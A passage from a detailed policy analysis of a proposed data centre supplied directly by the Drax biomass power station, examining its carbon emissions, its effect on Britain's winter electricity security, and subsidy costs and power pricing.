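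Some emissions are still counted. Drax reports 13kg per megawatt-hour for its generating sites, from sources such as fossil fuel and the methane and nitrous oxide that burning wood produces. Harvesting, processing and transporting the fuel adds the 87kg that counts towards the support contract's emissions limit. For a 500MW data centre, these supply-chain emissions would come to 0.38Mt a year, much of it emitted abroad or at sea.

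That is close to the 0.4Mt for the average grid, so phase two is unlikely to be much cleaner than phase one, even if wood is counted as zero. However, the grid figure leaves out the emissions from producing and transporting gas.

The rule prevents double counting, but it does not show that new growth has taken the carbon back out of the air. Drax accepts in its *Environment, Social and Governance (ESG) Sustainability Basis of Reporting* (2026) that biomass "should not automatically be assumed as 'carbon neutral'" and may help or damage the climate depending on its source. The company therefore buys only from regions where the forest's carbon stock is stable or rising, or where natural disturbances explain any fall. It argues that this shows that the land absorbs at least as much carbon as the station releases.

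Biofuelwatch's objection to region-wide tests applies here too. Suppose a region's forests gain 10Mt of carbon dioxide a year with the pellet trade and would have gained 12Mt without it. The region passes Drax's test even though the trade leaves an extra 2Mt a year in the atmosphere.

Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027* puts the fall in reported emissions from generation since 2012 at about 99 per cent. Most of that fall comes from switching to a fuel whose carbon dioxide this accounting does not count.

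### How long the forest takes to recover the carbon

Burning a tree releases its carbon immediately, but a replacement takes decades to grow and reabsorb it. Researchers call the carbon not yet reabsorbed a carbon debt. They usually measure how long it takes to reach parity, when the atmosphere holds no more carbon than if the power station had not burned the wood and the electricity had come from another source.

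The wait depends mostly on what would otherwise have happened to the wood. Sawdust left in a heap rots within years, so burning it only brings the emission forward. But a board factory might otherwise have used the sawdust, and would then have to find other wood. Thinnings might have died in the shade of larger trees or kept growing, and removing them lets the remaining trees grow faster. A healthy whole tree could have kept absorbing carbon for decades, unless the owner was going to fell it anyway.

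*Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?* (Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga, 2018) modelled forests in the eastern United States that supply pellets to replace coal. Wood reached carbon parity with coal 44 to 104 years after a clearcut, depending on forest type, provided the land stayed as forest. Replanting natural hardwood with fast-growing pine made the result worse, because a plantation holds less carbon when mature.

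*Not carbon neutral* (Booth, 2018) assumes, in the industry's favour, that pellets come from residues that would otherwise decay. It estimates that after ten years of continuous burning, 55 to 79 per cent of the emissions from making, moving and burning the pellets are still a net addition to the atmosphere, falling to 26 to 54 per cent after 40 years. Booth campaigns against burning wood for power, but the estimate depends mainly on how fast wood rots.

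The case for pellets is strongest where plantations already exist. Jonker, Junginger and Faaij (2014) studied softwood plantations in *Carbon payback period and carbon offset parity point of wood pellet production in the South-eastern United States*. For a whole landscape, where owners cut some plots while others grow, they concluded that carbon payback was hardly an issue. But when they assumed that owners would otherwise have protected the trees, parity took 12 to 46 years, again with pellets replacing coal.

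Pellet mills may also encourage landowners to keep land as forest or plant more of it, by raising the price of low-grade wood. Wang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2015) included such responses in *Carbon savings with transatlantic trade in pellets* and found that, counting changes in the forest, electricity from pellets caused 74 to 85 per cent less greenhouse gas than electricity from coal.

Much of this disagreement is about the alternative to burning wood rather than how trees grow. Most of these results are also less relevant to the data centre because they compare wood with coal, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Gas emits less than half as much as coal, so wood takes longer to reach parity with it. *When Biomass Electricity Demand Prompts Thinnings in Southern US Pine Plantations* (Buchholz, Gunn and Sharma, 2021) makes a more relevant comparison, between pellets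 from the US South and Britain's 2018 electricity mix, and finds that parity takes more than 40 years. The grid has become cleaner since 2018.

Ember quotes the European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which represents national science academies, as saying that using woody biomass for power "is not effective in mitigating climate change". That seems too sweeping for sawdust with no other use, but it is a reasonable description of the roundwood and thinnings that would probably make up much of the data centre's extra fuel. If that wood takes 40 years to reach carbon parity, a shipload burned in 2040 will not reach it until 2080, 30 years after Britain's deadline for net zero.

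### Compared with what?

Supplying a 500MW data centre directly would account for 4.5Mt of carbon dioxide a year, with 4.1Mt from the chimney and 0.38Mt from the supply chain. The forest can reabsorb some of the chimney carbon as it grows back, and some would have reached the air anyway as the wood rotted. The table shows how much of the chimney carbon the forest would have to reabsorb for Drax's net emissions to be no higher than those of each alternative.

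| What would happen otherwise | Emissions avoided | Share of chimney carbon to make good |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre runs on combined-cycle gas | 1.8Mt a year | About two-thirds |
| The data centre runs on average grid power | 0.4Mt a year | Almost all |
| Nobody builds it, and the generating units stay off | None | More than all |

Counting the emissions from producing and transporting gas would lower the first threshold to roughly 60 per cent. Gas is a realistic alternative for a data centre that needs power quickly. According to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026), the government plans strict environmental rules for new data centres but has not ruled out on-site fossil-fuel generation.

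In its early years, a new load causes emissions closer to those of gas generation than to the grid average that companies use in their emissions accounts. When demand rises by 500MW on a calm evening, wind farms cannot increase their output, so the extra electricity comes mostly from gas plants, imports or storage. Over a decade or more, steady demand could also pay for new wind farms or nuclear plants, which would bring the emissions it causes back towards the average.

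The increase in emissions depends just as much on what Drax would have done without the data centre. If the units would have been off, Drax burns more wood and the full 4.1Mt is new. A promise that the data centre will take nothing from the grid holds only in this case. If Drax would have generated the same 4.4TWh for the grid, its chimney emissions stay the same, and the increase comes from whatever replaces that electricity elsewhere. If gas replaces it, the increase would be about 1.8Mt a year.

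Baringa estimated that keeping Drax open would save about 4Mt of carbon dioxide over the four years of the support contract, mainly by displacing gas and imports, but this depends heavily on counting emissions from burning wood as zero. Generating up to the support cap would release about 23Mt from the chimney in the same period, so there is a saving only if the forest reabsorbs more than four-fifths of that. The estimate also assumes that the station runs when power is expensive and gas plants are busy. A data centre would keep a unit running on windy nights too, when there is less gas to displace.

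#### Ten years at 500MW

If the data centre ran at full power for ten years and all of its electricity were extra generation, the chimney and the supply chain together would release about 45Mt of carbon dioxide. A combined-cycle gas plant generating the same amount of electricity would release about 18Mt.

By Booth's ratios, 25Mt to 36Mt of the 45Mt would still be a net addition at the end of the decade, so wood would clearly add more carbon dioxide than gas. If the data centre were to run for 40 years, wood's net addition would be 47Mt to 97Mt, against 70Mt for gas, so wood could add either more or less than gas.

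The findings of Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite. If coal emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, their savings imply 0.15 to 0.26 tonnes for pellets, or 7Mt to 11Mt over the ten years. On that basis, wood would emit much less than gas.

Booth's range seems the better guide to the first decade. The market response in the other study depends on landowners planting or keeping forest because they expect years of demand, and nobody can yet guarantee them that the data centre will be built. Booth's range may also understate the project's emissions, since Booth assumes that all the fuel is residues.

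### The carbon-negative data centre

In York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority's *York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone*, Drax's development director described the carbon-negative data centre in the failed Growth Zone bid only as "potential". It would depend on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). If trees absorb carbon dioxide and the station buries it after burning them, the atmosphere can end up with less than before.

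In the design for Drax, a liquid solvent would absorb carbon dioxide from the cooled flue gas. Steam would then heat the solvent to release the carbon dioxide, and compressors would prepare it for a pipeline to permanent storage under the North Sea. The Environment Agency asked Drax to confirm it would capture 95 per cent of the carbon dioxide, according to the agency's *Determination of an Application for an Environmental Permit* (2026).

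Solvent-based carbon capture typically reduces a plant's output by 20 to 30 per cent, because steam that heats the solvent cannot drive the turbine and compressing the carbon dioxide uses electricity. At 25 per cent, a 645MW unit would have about 480MW left to sell, so one unit could no longer supply a 500MW data centre.

To deliver 4.4TWh after these losses, Drax would have to generate about 5.8TWh and burn 3.0Mt of pellets rather than 2.3Mt. The wood would release 5.5Mt of carbon dioxide, of which the equipment would capture 5.2Mt. The remaining 0.3Mt would escape, and the supply chain would add 0.5Mt. If the forest reabsorbed all the carbon in the wood, the net removal would be 4.7Mt a year.

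Net emissions stay negative as long as the forest reabsorbs more than about 14 per cent of the wood's carbon, which even many critical studies would accept over a few decades. A negative result would be even easier to reach in official accounts. As Harrison-Broninski points out, these count emissions from burning wood as zero, so Drax could claim to be carbon-negative after capturing only some of them. Capturing a tenth would be enough to outweigh emissions from the supply chain.

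A data centre's constant demand would also keep expensive capture equipment in use. Baringa credits BECCS with removing 4Mt a year per unit, which would require the unit to run at a load factor of about 80 per cent. At 27 per cent it would capture only about 1.4Mt. The need for a high load factor may be why Drax describes a data centre as complementary to its BECCS plans.

### Permits without funding

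Drax has no full-scale capture plant, but it has most of the permissions for one. Keating reports in *'Negative emissions': Government gives planning green light to Drax BECCS project* that the government granted planning consent. The Environment Agency then issued a permit for Units 1 and 2 in August 2026, after three public consultations. Operation still depends on government money, Salvador (2026) reports in *Drax receives carbon-capture permit as funding question remains*. The agency must issue a permit if an applicant meets the legal requirements, according to its *Environmental permit variation granted to Drax Power Limited*, so the permit is not an endorsement of the project.

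Drax wrote down the value of its British BECCS project by £48m in its 2025 results but kept it as a long-term option, according to Bioenergy Insight's *Drax posts record renewable generation*. E&E News' *Britain's £22B green gamble hits trouble* reports that the company shelved the plan and blamed the "current regulatory environment" in Britain and the United States. In its half-year results, Drax did not mention capture and said it expected to spend about £100m on growth in 2026, including batteries, hydro upgrades and gas turbines.

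Ember, which wants wood-burning to end, estimates that the subsidy would have to be around £30bn. By comparison, the government has committed up to £21.7bn over 25 years to launch the entire British carbon capture industry.

Ministers have not ruled out BECCS. In July 2026, DESNZ's response to Lord Whitehead's review, *Independent review on greenhouse gas removals* (2026), said that officials were still developing a way to pay for large BECCS power stations. The review had recommended minimising imported biomass, and Drax buys more than 99 per cent of its wood abroad. The department replied only that it would continue to assess the role of imports.

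The prime minister has changed since then and, according to Carbon Brief, the October Budget took £700m from hydrogen and carbon capture projects to help pay for defence. Two days later Esterson (2026), who chairs the Commons energy committee, wrote to the energy secretary asking which projects the government would delay or drop. Large capture plants take years to build, and Drax's has neither a funding contract nor an investment decision. It is very unlikely to be working before the support contract ends in March 2031, so the carbon dioxide from phase two would at first be released into the air.

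### What a tenant could report

Most large technology companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary accounting standards. The protocol classes emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2, and companies following it should calculate them in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions rate of the local grid, while the market-based method reflects the company's contracts and certificates.

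For the 100MW first phase, the location-based figure would be about 0.09Mt a year if the machines ran constantly. The tenant could reduce its market-based figure to zero or nearly zero by buying renewable certificates, but this would not change which power stations were running.

On a private cable, the tenant could generally use the emissions rate of Drax's own generators, as long as nobody sold the certificates for the same power to someone else. At 500MW, a full set of accounts would then contain three entries:

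- Scope 2 would show no carbon dioxide from the wood, but it would include methane, nitrous oxide and any fossil fuel the units used. At Drax's reported average for its generating sites, this would be about 0.06Mt a year.
- Scope 3, which covers a company's wider supply chain, would include up to 0.38Mt for producing and delivering the pellets.
- A separate line outside the scopes would show about 4.1Mt of biogenic carbon dioxide.

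A tenant could truthfully say that it used electricity that British rules class as renewable, but not that the power was "zero-emission". To claim carbon neutrality, it would need evidence about the particular forests, and it would depend heavily on Drax's sourcing data for that evidence. Drax reported in July 2026 that the Financial Conduct Authority had closed its investigation into the company's past statements about sourcing without taking action, but the closure does not show how quickly the forests recover.

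Even with carbon capture working, the tenant might not be able to call its data centre carbon-negative. Drax would probably want to sell the removals as credits to airlines or other companies with emissions to offset, and the tenant could not count any tonne that Drax had sold to another company.

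## Electricity supply to the rest of Britain

From April 2027 the government will pay Drax to be ready when Britain is short of power. A directly supplied data centre would take 500MW from the same station at all times, including during those shortages. A country can have ample electricity over a year and still run short for three hours on a January evening, so the effect on other users is different for dependable power at the winter peak, measured in megawatts, and for energy over the year, measured in terawatt-hours.

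### The winter peak

With all four units at full power, Drax can send 2,580MW to the grid. If 500MW went to the data centre, 2,080MW would be left for everyone else.

The usual measure of Britain's safety buffer is the capacity margin, the surplus of dependable supply over expected demand at the winter peak. NESO counts each kind of plant at less than its full capacity to allow for breakdowns and still weather. NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) forecast a margin of 5.9GW for the winter of 2026/27, based on 30,000 combinations of weather, breakdowns and imports. The previous year's *Winter Outlook* gave 6.1GW, up from 5.2GW the winter before.

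The rows after the first are calculations of how this winter's margin would change if the data centre already existed or Drax had closed.

| Situation | Margin | Share of peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| NESO's forecast for 2026/27 | 5.9GW | 9.5% |
| With a 500MW data centre | 5.4GW | 8.6% |
| With a 1GW data centre | 4.9GW | 7.8% |
| Without Drax's 2.2GW of dependable capacity | 3.7GW | 6.0% |

These percentages imply a peak of about 62GW. In its review of last winter, NESO put the highest national demand at 47.3GW. The larger figure presumably allows for colder weather and includes demand that small generators meet on local networks.

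A 500MW data centre would use about a twelfth of the margin and leave it wider than in 2024/25. Britain got through that winter, but during a cold, windless spell in January 2025 the price of power briefly reached £2,900 per megawatt-hour, 40 times the average, according to Drax's *Price matters*.

However, phase two of the data centre will not open before 2028, and the margin in later winters depends largely on how much capacity the government buys. It holds one capacity market auction about four years ahead of each winter and another a year ahead. The official standard allows an average of three hours a year in which NESO would have to take emergency measures, but the government has usually bought enough capacity to keep the expected average below that.

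The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) reviews NESO's recommendation to secure 5.0GW of capacity in the one-year-ahead auction for 2027/28 and 41.4GW in the four-year-ahead auction for 2030/31. NESO expects peak demand to grow by 22 per cent over the next decade.

An extra 500MW is small compared with the uncertainty in these forecasts. For 2027/28, NESO assumes that 3.5GW of expected capacity will not be available, for reasons it cannot yet identify. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026) raised its one-year-ahead auction target for 2026/27 by 0.5GW, to 6.3GW, partly to cover such shortfalls. The auction secured 7.2GW, according to Electrical Review's *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast*.

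The government could therefore replace 500MW if it had enough warning. That much dependable capacity would cost about £14m a year at £27.10 per kilowatt a year, the price in the four-year-ahead auction for 2029/30. But that auction is over, and the one for 2030/31 is due in early 2027, probably before Drax has consent for direct supply. If so, the government would have to buy the replacement a year ahead, and the panel warns that this may mean less choice and a high price.

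Planners may also have allowed for the data centre already. Electrical Review reports that NESO expects Britain to have about 5.2GW of data centres by 2030, using just over 20TWh a year. If that figure includes the Drax data centre, Britain needs no more capacity than NESO has recommended. However, NESO might leave a directly supplied data centre out of its demand forecast because it is not a grid customer, while still counting all of Drax's 2.2GW as available to the grid. The forecast would then be 500MW too optimistic. The panel could not establish how far NESO's assumptions already allow for on-site generation at data centres, so this is worth checking before anyone grants consent.

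### Direct supply and grid supply compared

Critics can say that direct supply would take 500MW from the grid, and supporters can answer that the data centre would place no demand on it, but both are describing the same physical situation. For example, on a winter evening other users might need 60,000MW, and every other power station, wind farm and import cable might together be able to supply the same amount.

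| Arrangement | Drax to the grid | Other supply | Demand on the grid | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 2,580MW | 60,000MW | 60,000MW | 2,580MW |
| Data centre elsewhere, grid supply | 2,580MW | 60,000MW | 60,500MW | 2,080MW |
| Data centre at Drax, grid supply | 2,580MW | 60,000MW | 60,500MW | 2,080MW |
| Data centre at Drax, direct supply | 2,080MW | 60,000MW | 60,000MW | 2,080MW |

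The last three rows are the same for everyone else, apart from small losses in the wires, because the computers use 500MW wherever they are and a private cable changes neither supply nor demand. If the data centre would be built in Britain anyway, supplying it directly from Drax does not make the national peak harder to meet. If it is built only because the Drax site is available, the whole 500MW is additional demand.

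With a direct supply, the data centre could keep running in a severe electricity shortage while nearby homes lost power, unless its connection terms or the government's consent required it to stop. In such a shortage, network companies disconnect customers on NESO's instruction. If the data centre drew its power from the grid instead, it would be an obvious one to disconnect, as a single customer using 500MW.

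Backup from the grid would extend this advantage. The government expects about 2.2GW of Drax's 2.6GW to be dependable. If the data centre had a firm right to import from the grid whenever its unit failed, it would effectively reserve a full 500MW of that dependable supply, leaving 1.7GW for others. If it instead shut down whenever its unit failed, it would take about 75MW less on average, because it would share the risk of breakdown.

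The table also assumes that the same plants run in every case. This is reasonable for an evening when supply is tight and every available plant runs, but not for the rest of the year.

### Replacing the electricity over a year

A 500MW data centre running constantly at full load would use 4.4TWh a year, equal to 1.4 per cent of UK demand in 2025. Its actual use may well be lower. NESO's forecast for 2030 implies that data centres will draw an average of only 44 per cent of their connected capacity, which would be 1.9TWh a year for a 500MW site. Department for Energy Security and Net Zero advisers note that NESO has recently cut its utilisation assumptions sharply.

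If Drax generated the data centre's 4.4TWh on top of the 6.1TWh it can sell with support, no other plant would have to produce more over the year. If the 4.4TWh came out of the 6.1TWh, other plants would have to replace it.

Baringa's modelling gives a rough indication of which sources would replace Drax's electricity. Baringa estimates that over the four years of the support contract, Drax would displace about 9.6TWh of gas generation, 6TWh of imports and 0.5TWh of renewable output. These total only 16TWh, while Drax would generate some 24TWh, so much of the remainder may be exported. Replacing 4.4TWh a year in the same proportions would take 2.6TWh from gas plants, 1.6TWh from imports and a little from wind and solar. Existing gas plants could produce the extra 2.6TWh, which is less than 5 per cent of annual gas generation in Baringa's model.

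It is harder to ensure that those plants are available at the peak. NESO's *Resource Adequacy in the 2030s* (2025) reports that more than half of the gas fleet has operated for over 20 years. NESO still expects to need gas plants without carbon capture in 2040, mostly for a few short periods a year. Refurbishment is the quickest way to keep them, and owners of about 12.8GW of refurbished plant won agreements in the auction for 2029/30. New plants would take longer, partly because manufacturers' lead times have grown. In *Statement by the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero*, Shanks (2025) gave the "significant risks" of relying on new gas plants in the time available as a reason for keeping Drax.

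### Windy days

The UK government considered supporting Drax without a cap on output. It rejected the idea partly because unlimited support "risks displacing more intermittent renewables", according to its *Transitional support mechanism for large-scale biomass generators* (2025). Baringa's model suggests that, with the cap, Drax would reduce renewable output by only 0.1 per cent.

A directly supplied data centre would keep at least one unit at Drax burning wood even when Britain has so much wind that some turbines have to switch off. During those hours, Drax would burn about 260 tonnes of pellets an hour to supply a 500MW data centre that could have used some of the surplus wind power if it were on the grid. Over 1,000 such hours a year, Britain would waste 0.5TWh of wind power and burn about 260,000 tonnes of pellets.

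Gwilliam, the Drax employee responsible for the power station's future, writes in *The UK needs to think differently about its electrical infrastructure* that data centres can influence when power stations run and how much carbon the electricity system emits, and argues for planning them as part of that system. This is a good argument against running a data centre on wood regardless of the weather.

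The partners could avoid much of the waste by supplying the data centre from Drax when electricity was scarce and from the grid when wind was plentiful. Baringa lists a minimum output of 300MW for each unit and a minimum stop of six hours, so Drax could switch a unit off for a windy night. In windy spells shorter than six hours, Drax could turn the unit down to 300MW and the data centre could import the other 200MW from the grid.

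This would need up to 500MW of import rights, and the tenant would pay network charges and levies on the power it imported. It might still save money, because each megawatt-hour from the grid would avoid burning half a tonne of pellets. The partners have not proposed this, but it would fit the purpose of the support contract much better than constant generation.

### Drax's position on the network

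A data centre at Drax supplied from the grid would not use all of Britain's surplus wind power, because the grid cannot carry much of that surplus to Drax. The best-known bottleneck is between Scotland and England. When the lines there are full, Scottish wind farms have to switch off even if people in England could use the power. Drax is south of the bottleneck, so on those days a data centre there would mostly draw on generators in England. The same data centre in Scotland would use more of the surplus Scottish wind power.

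Drax is better placed than a site near London. It is north of the lines that carry power through the Midlands to the south, and close to the Humber and the Yorkshire coast, where large offshore wind farms connect. When these lines are full, extra demand at Drax could use power that could not otherwise be sent south.

Drax should become a better location for a data centre when Eastern Green Link 2 opens, which its developers plan for 2029. This undersea cable will carry up to 2GW, including Scottish wind power, from Peterhead to a converter station beside Drax. Phase two of the data centre is due at about the same time. If the data centre is running on wood-fired electricity by then, the wind power will have to travel further south to be used.

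Nobody has published an estimate of how many hours a year a data centre at Drax would relieve a bottleneck. The number depends on how quickly the network companies build new lines. Enerdata's *UK must commit GBP89bn to modernize its power network* reports NESO's warning that the cost of balancing the grid could triple between 2031 and 2035 if upgrades are late. Delays on the lines south of Drax would make it more useful to supply the data centre from the grid, but delays further north would stop Scottish wind power from reaching it.

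Drax's own quarterly market analysis, *Low emission energy reshapes Britain's grid*, recommends building data centres near strong grid connections and low-carbon generation, and making their demand flexible. This supports supplying the data centre from the grid much more than it supports a private supply that runs at a constant level regardless of the weather.

### NESO's advice about losing Drax

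NESO records that it sent the government its advice on large biomass plants on 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before ministers announced the outline support contract. NESO had studied what would happen from 2027 to 2031 if support ended for both Drax and Lynemouth, a much smaller biomass plant in Northumberland.

NESO (2025) concluded in its public summary that without these plants, supply would not be secure "in scenarios with additional supply losses". Supply would therefore be at risk only if Britain also lost other sources, perhaps because a nuclear station closed early or import cables failed. NESO thought alternatives could replace these plants but were less certain to be ready on time.

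The summary does not give the size of those additional losses. NESO refused to release the full advice, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for commercial interests. A requester argued that the advice was environmental information, which is subject to different disclosure rules, but NESO's legal director upheld the refusal in May 2025.

NESO tested the loss of about 2.9GW, and a 500MW data centre would remove about a sixth of that. Its conclusion supports keeping the station open, but does not show whether the rest of Britain can do without 500MW of the station's output. The system might cope easily, or it might need that 500MW on the evenings when supply is tightest. NESO could find out by repeating the analysis with 500MW less from Drax, and the government should ask for that before it decides on consent.

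The government's Clean Power 2030 plan calls for 2GW to 7GW of low-carbon power stations that can run on request, including biomass, according to HSF Kramer's *The UK Government Offers Transitional Support Mechanism for Large Scale Biomass Generators*. As a rough comparison, Drax and Lynemouth would still provide about 2.4GW after 500MW went to the data centre, which is near the bottom of that range.

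### Baringa's £1.6bn to £3.1bn saving

The most detailed public case for keeping Drax open is a study that Drax commissioned from Baringa. Baringa compared running the station under the outline support contract with closing it in March 2027. It simulated the European electricity market under four sets of assumptions about demand, fuel prices and carbon prices, and estimated the effect on the capacity market separately.

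Baringa put the total saving at £1.6bn to £3.1bn over four years, in 2023 money. Its central estimate has four parts.

| Effect of keeping Drax open | Saving or cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Lower wholesale electricity prices | £1,814m saved |
| Top-ups paid to Drax | £1,847m cost |
| Higher top-ups to other generators, because prices are lower | £393m cost |
| Less capacity to buy, at a lower auction price | £2,694m saved |
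| Total | £2,268m saved |

Without the capacity market saving, keeping Drax open would cost £426m. Baringa reasons that if the government already has Drax, it can set a lower auction target and doesn't need the most expensive bids. Every winning plant receives the same price, so rejecting those bids lowers the price paid to all the others.

A serious weakness in this part of the study is that Baringa lowers the auction target by 2,640MW, the dependable capacity of Drax and Lynemouth together, but counts only Drax's top-ups as a cost. Lynemouth would need its own subsidy, which the government has since referred for review (Subsidy Advice Unit, *Referral of the proposed subsidy to EP Lynemouth Power Limited*). Using the government's figure of 2.2GW for Drax alone would cut the capacity saving by a sixth and reduce the central total to about £1.8bn.

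The top of the published range is also hard to reproduce. Baringa estimates a capacity saving of £640m to £1,030m a year for three years, or £1.5bn to £2.7bn in total after subtracting the £426m. Drax's *Price matters* presents almost the same amounts, £640m to £1bn, as the saving "from 2027 to 2031", which a reader could easily take as the total, although Baringa's study clearly gives them as annual amounts.

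Baringa acknowledges another source of overestimation. If Drax closed, the government would buy other plants, which would also hold down wholesale prices. The model includes the cost of buying them but not their effect on prices. Baringa thinks the difference would be small because most of the replacements would be gas plants that are expensive to run. On the other hand, the model leaves out the value of Drax's services in keeping the grid stable, and assumes that the units break down about twice as often as they have in the past.

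#### With 500MW withdrawn

Baringa's figures can be roughly adjusted to include a data centre, which Baringa did not model. The adjustment leaves out Lynemouth and assumes that the data centre is new demand, runs throughout the contract and reduces the capacity saving in proportion to its size.

- If Drax supplied the data centre on top of its 6.1TWh for the grid, the capacity saving would fall by about £510m and the total from £1.8bn to £1.3bn.
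- If the data centre's electricity came out of the 6.1TWh and still earned top-ups, the total would fall to about £0.3bn, because the grid would lose most of the benefit of lower prices while consumers paid the same subsidy.

The £0.3bn is probably a little low, since Drax would save its remaining grid output for the most expensive hours. In practice, phase two would run for only part of the contract, so the reductions would be smaller in both cases. If the data centre would otherwise draw from the grid elsewhere, direct supply would not reduce the benefit, because it would also remove the data centre's demand from the grid.

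The support contract can therefore still be justified alongside a 500MW data centre, provided that Drax generates the extra electricity itself and still delivers its supported output when prices are high. There is almost no case for the contract if the data centre's electricity counts towards the supported output, so the metering terms matter a great deal.

### Cutting the computing load at the peak

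The loss at the peak would be temporary if the data centre agreed to stop when Britain was short of power. National Grid and Emerald AI announced a British trial of this idea for late 2025. Emerald AI's software controls a data centre's power use by slowing or rescheduling less urgent computing jobs when the grid is under pressure. National Grid hopes data centres that can do this will be able to connect sooner, because the network usually has room outside a few peak periods.

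The announcement gave no target for the size or length of the cut. Emerald AI reported that a test in Phoenix, Arizona, earlier in 2025 reduced the power use of 256 chips by 25 per cent for three hours. The same percentage cut at a 500MW data centre would free 125MW. But the Phoenix machines drew well under a megawatt, so the test shows that the software can work, but not that a tenant would allow a cut on this scale.

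A data centre used only for training could stop almost completely. An idle hour would waste £230,000 of equipment cost, or £460 for every megawatt-hour not used. Stopping would therefore be profitable whenever the data centre could resell its electricity for more than about £460 per megawatt-hour. At the January 2025 peak of £2,900 per megawatt-hour, an hour's electricity would have been worth £1.45m. Such prices are rare, so the tenant would lose little computing time over a year.

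In a sudden shortage, a directly supplied data centre with a firm obligation to stop could leave Britain with more electricity than it would have without one. The unit serving the data centre would already be hot, so its 500MW could go to the grid as soon as the computers stopped, and the unit could then increase its output to 645MW. If every unit were cold, the electricity would arrive much more slowly. According to Baringa, Drax can start only one unit every three hours, so the fourth would begin starting nine hours after the first.

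A long shortage would be harder to cover. NESO tests its plans against the weather of February 1986, which was cold and still for long periods. It expects a small number of such weather patterns to cause most of the risk in future. The data centre could stop for a few hours every evening during such weather, but a tenant might refuse to leave £10bn of equipment idle for a week.

The government could make the obligation a condition of its consent, with a maximum number of hours a year and a penalty for failing to stop. NESO would also need to test that the data centre can stop, as it tests power stations. It could not safely count on a voluntary promise when deciding how much other capacity Britain needs. NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* calls for 10GW to 12GW of flexible demand by 2030, and a fully interruptible 500MW data centre would provide 4 or 5 per cent of that.

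### If Drax would otherwise close in 2031

On its project page, Drax argues that the data centre would give the station a long-term future and can "help protect UK energy security". This is the best supply argument for the project, but it depends on what would happen to the station without the data centre. If the station would otherwise close when its support ends in March 2031, the project should be compared with having no station.

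The table shows how much dependable capacity would be left for other users after 2031. It counts each unit at 550MW, a quarter of the government's 2.2GW, and assumes that the data centre draws its full load at the peak.

| Outcome after 2031 | 500MW data centre | 1GW data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Drax closes and nobody builds the data centre | 0 | 0 |
| Drax closes and the data centre is elsewhere on the grid | 500MW deficit | 1,000MW deficit |
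| Drax keeps four units | 1,700MW surplus | 1,200MW surplus |
| Drax keeps only the units needed to supply the data centre and cover one failure | 600MW surplus (two units) | 650MW surplus (three units) |

Other users would have more power at the peak in every outcome in which Drax stays open than if it closed. How much more depends on how many units Drax keeps. A data centre contract gives the company a reason to maintain two or three, but not necessarily a fourth that would run only on a few winter evenings. If the government wants all four, it may have to pay for the others or make keeping them a condition of any new support.

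The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's panel notes that NESO, in its forecast for 2031/32, assumes large biomass plants will move into the capacity market when their support contracts end. On that assumption, Drax would stay available without a data centre, and supplying one would take 500MW or 1GW from the grid.

NESO's assumption may be optimistic. At a recent price of £27.10 per kilowatt, capacity payments for 2.2GW would come to about £60m a year, compared with about £470m in top-ups under the support contract. If the government is right that Drax would lose money at market prices, £60m may not be enough to keep it open.

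NESO expects higher peak demand to add about 1.5GW to the capacity Britain needs in 2031/32. If Drax closed in 2031, Britain would have to find 3.7GW in total. Ember's *UK biomass phase-out is now in sight* argues that Britain can build a system that no longer needs large biomass plants, and four years is long enough to build batteries and refurbish gas plants if the government starts early. Waiting to see whether a data centre keeps Drax open would use up much of that time.

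## The price of the power, who pays, and Drax after 2031

Drax and its partners have not published a price for the electricity in phase two, or a formula for setting one. The estimates here suggest £110 to £160 per megawatt-hour. That is well above the wholesale price, but a large customer on the grid also pays network charges and levies, which bring its total cost to about the same level.

### The strike price as a guide

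The strike price is a reasonable starting point because Drax and the government both accepted it as enough to keep the station open until 2031. The new strike price of £109.90 in 2012 money is about £151 in 2023–24 money, and prices have risen since. Drax's existing CfD covers one unit at £100 in 2012 money, which Drax puts at about £147 for the year to March 2027. If the new price rises in the same way, it will be about £162 that year, a fairer figure to compare with today's market prices.

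The strike price is only a rough guide to the cost of supplying a data centre. It has to recover the cost of keeping four units ready through sales of only 6.1TWh a year. A 500MW data centre would buy another 4.4TWh a year from the same station, so the cost of keeping the units ready would be lower per megawatt-hour.

The strike price also includes a profit, though Pocklington told MPs that the expected return was generally below that of regulated monopolies and comparable listed companies. Drax hopes to earn more than the strike price by generating in expensive hours, whereas a data centre would take power in cheap hours too.

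### Building a price from the costs

Fuel is by far the largest cost. Most pellets are sold under private long-term contracts, so the price used here, £160 to £200 a tonne delivered to the station, is an assumption. Generating one megawatt-hour takes 0.517 tonnes of pellets, which cost £83 to £103 at that price.

The rest can be estimated from Drax's earnings forecast. According to Argus Media's *Utility Drax outlook strong to 2031 on deal with UK gov* (2025), the company expects adjusted EBITDA of £100m to £200m a year from the station under the support contract. Drax said when it signed that the lower strike price had not changed its expectations. At £162 per megawatt-hour, 6.1TWh would bring in about £990m a year. Subtracting the expected earnings gives costs of roughly £790m to £890m, or £129 to £146 per megawatt-hour. After fuel and about £5 per megawatt-hour for other costs that rise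 with output, around £240m a year is left for staff, maintenance, business rates and other costs that Drax pays whether or not the units run.

What the data centre should pay depends heavily on how much of that £240m it covers.

| Treatment of fixed costs | Fuel | Other running costs | Fixed costs | Total, £/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre pays none | 83–103 | 5 | 0 | 88–108 |
| 500MW data centre shares them with 6.1TWh for the grid | 83–103 | 5 | 23 | 111–131 |
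| 1GW data centre covers them all after 2031 | 83–103 | 5 | 27 | 115–135 |
| 500MW data centre covers them all after 2031 | 83–103 | 5 | 55 | 143–163 |

These totals exclude profit on the deal and any major new investment. Drax could reduce the last total by closing one or two units, or by also earning money from the grid.

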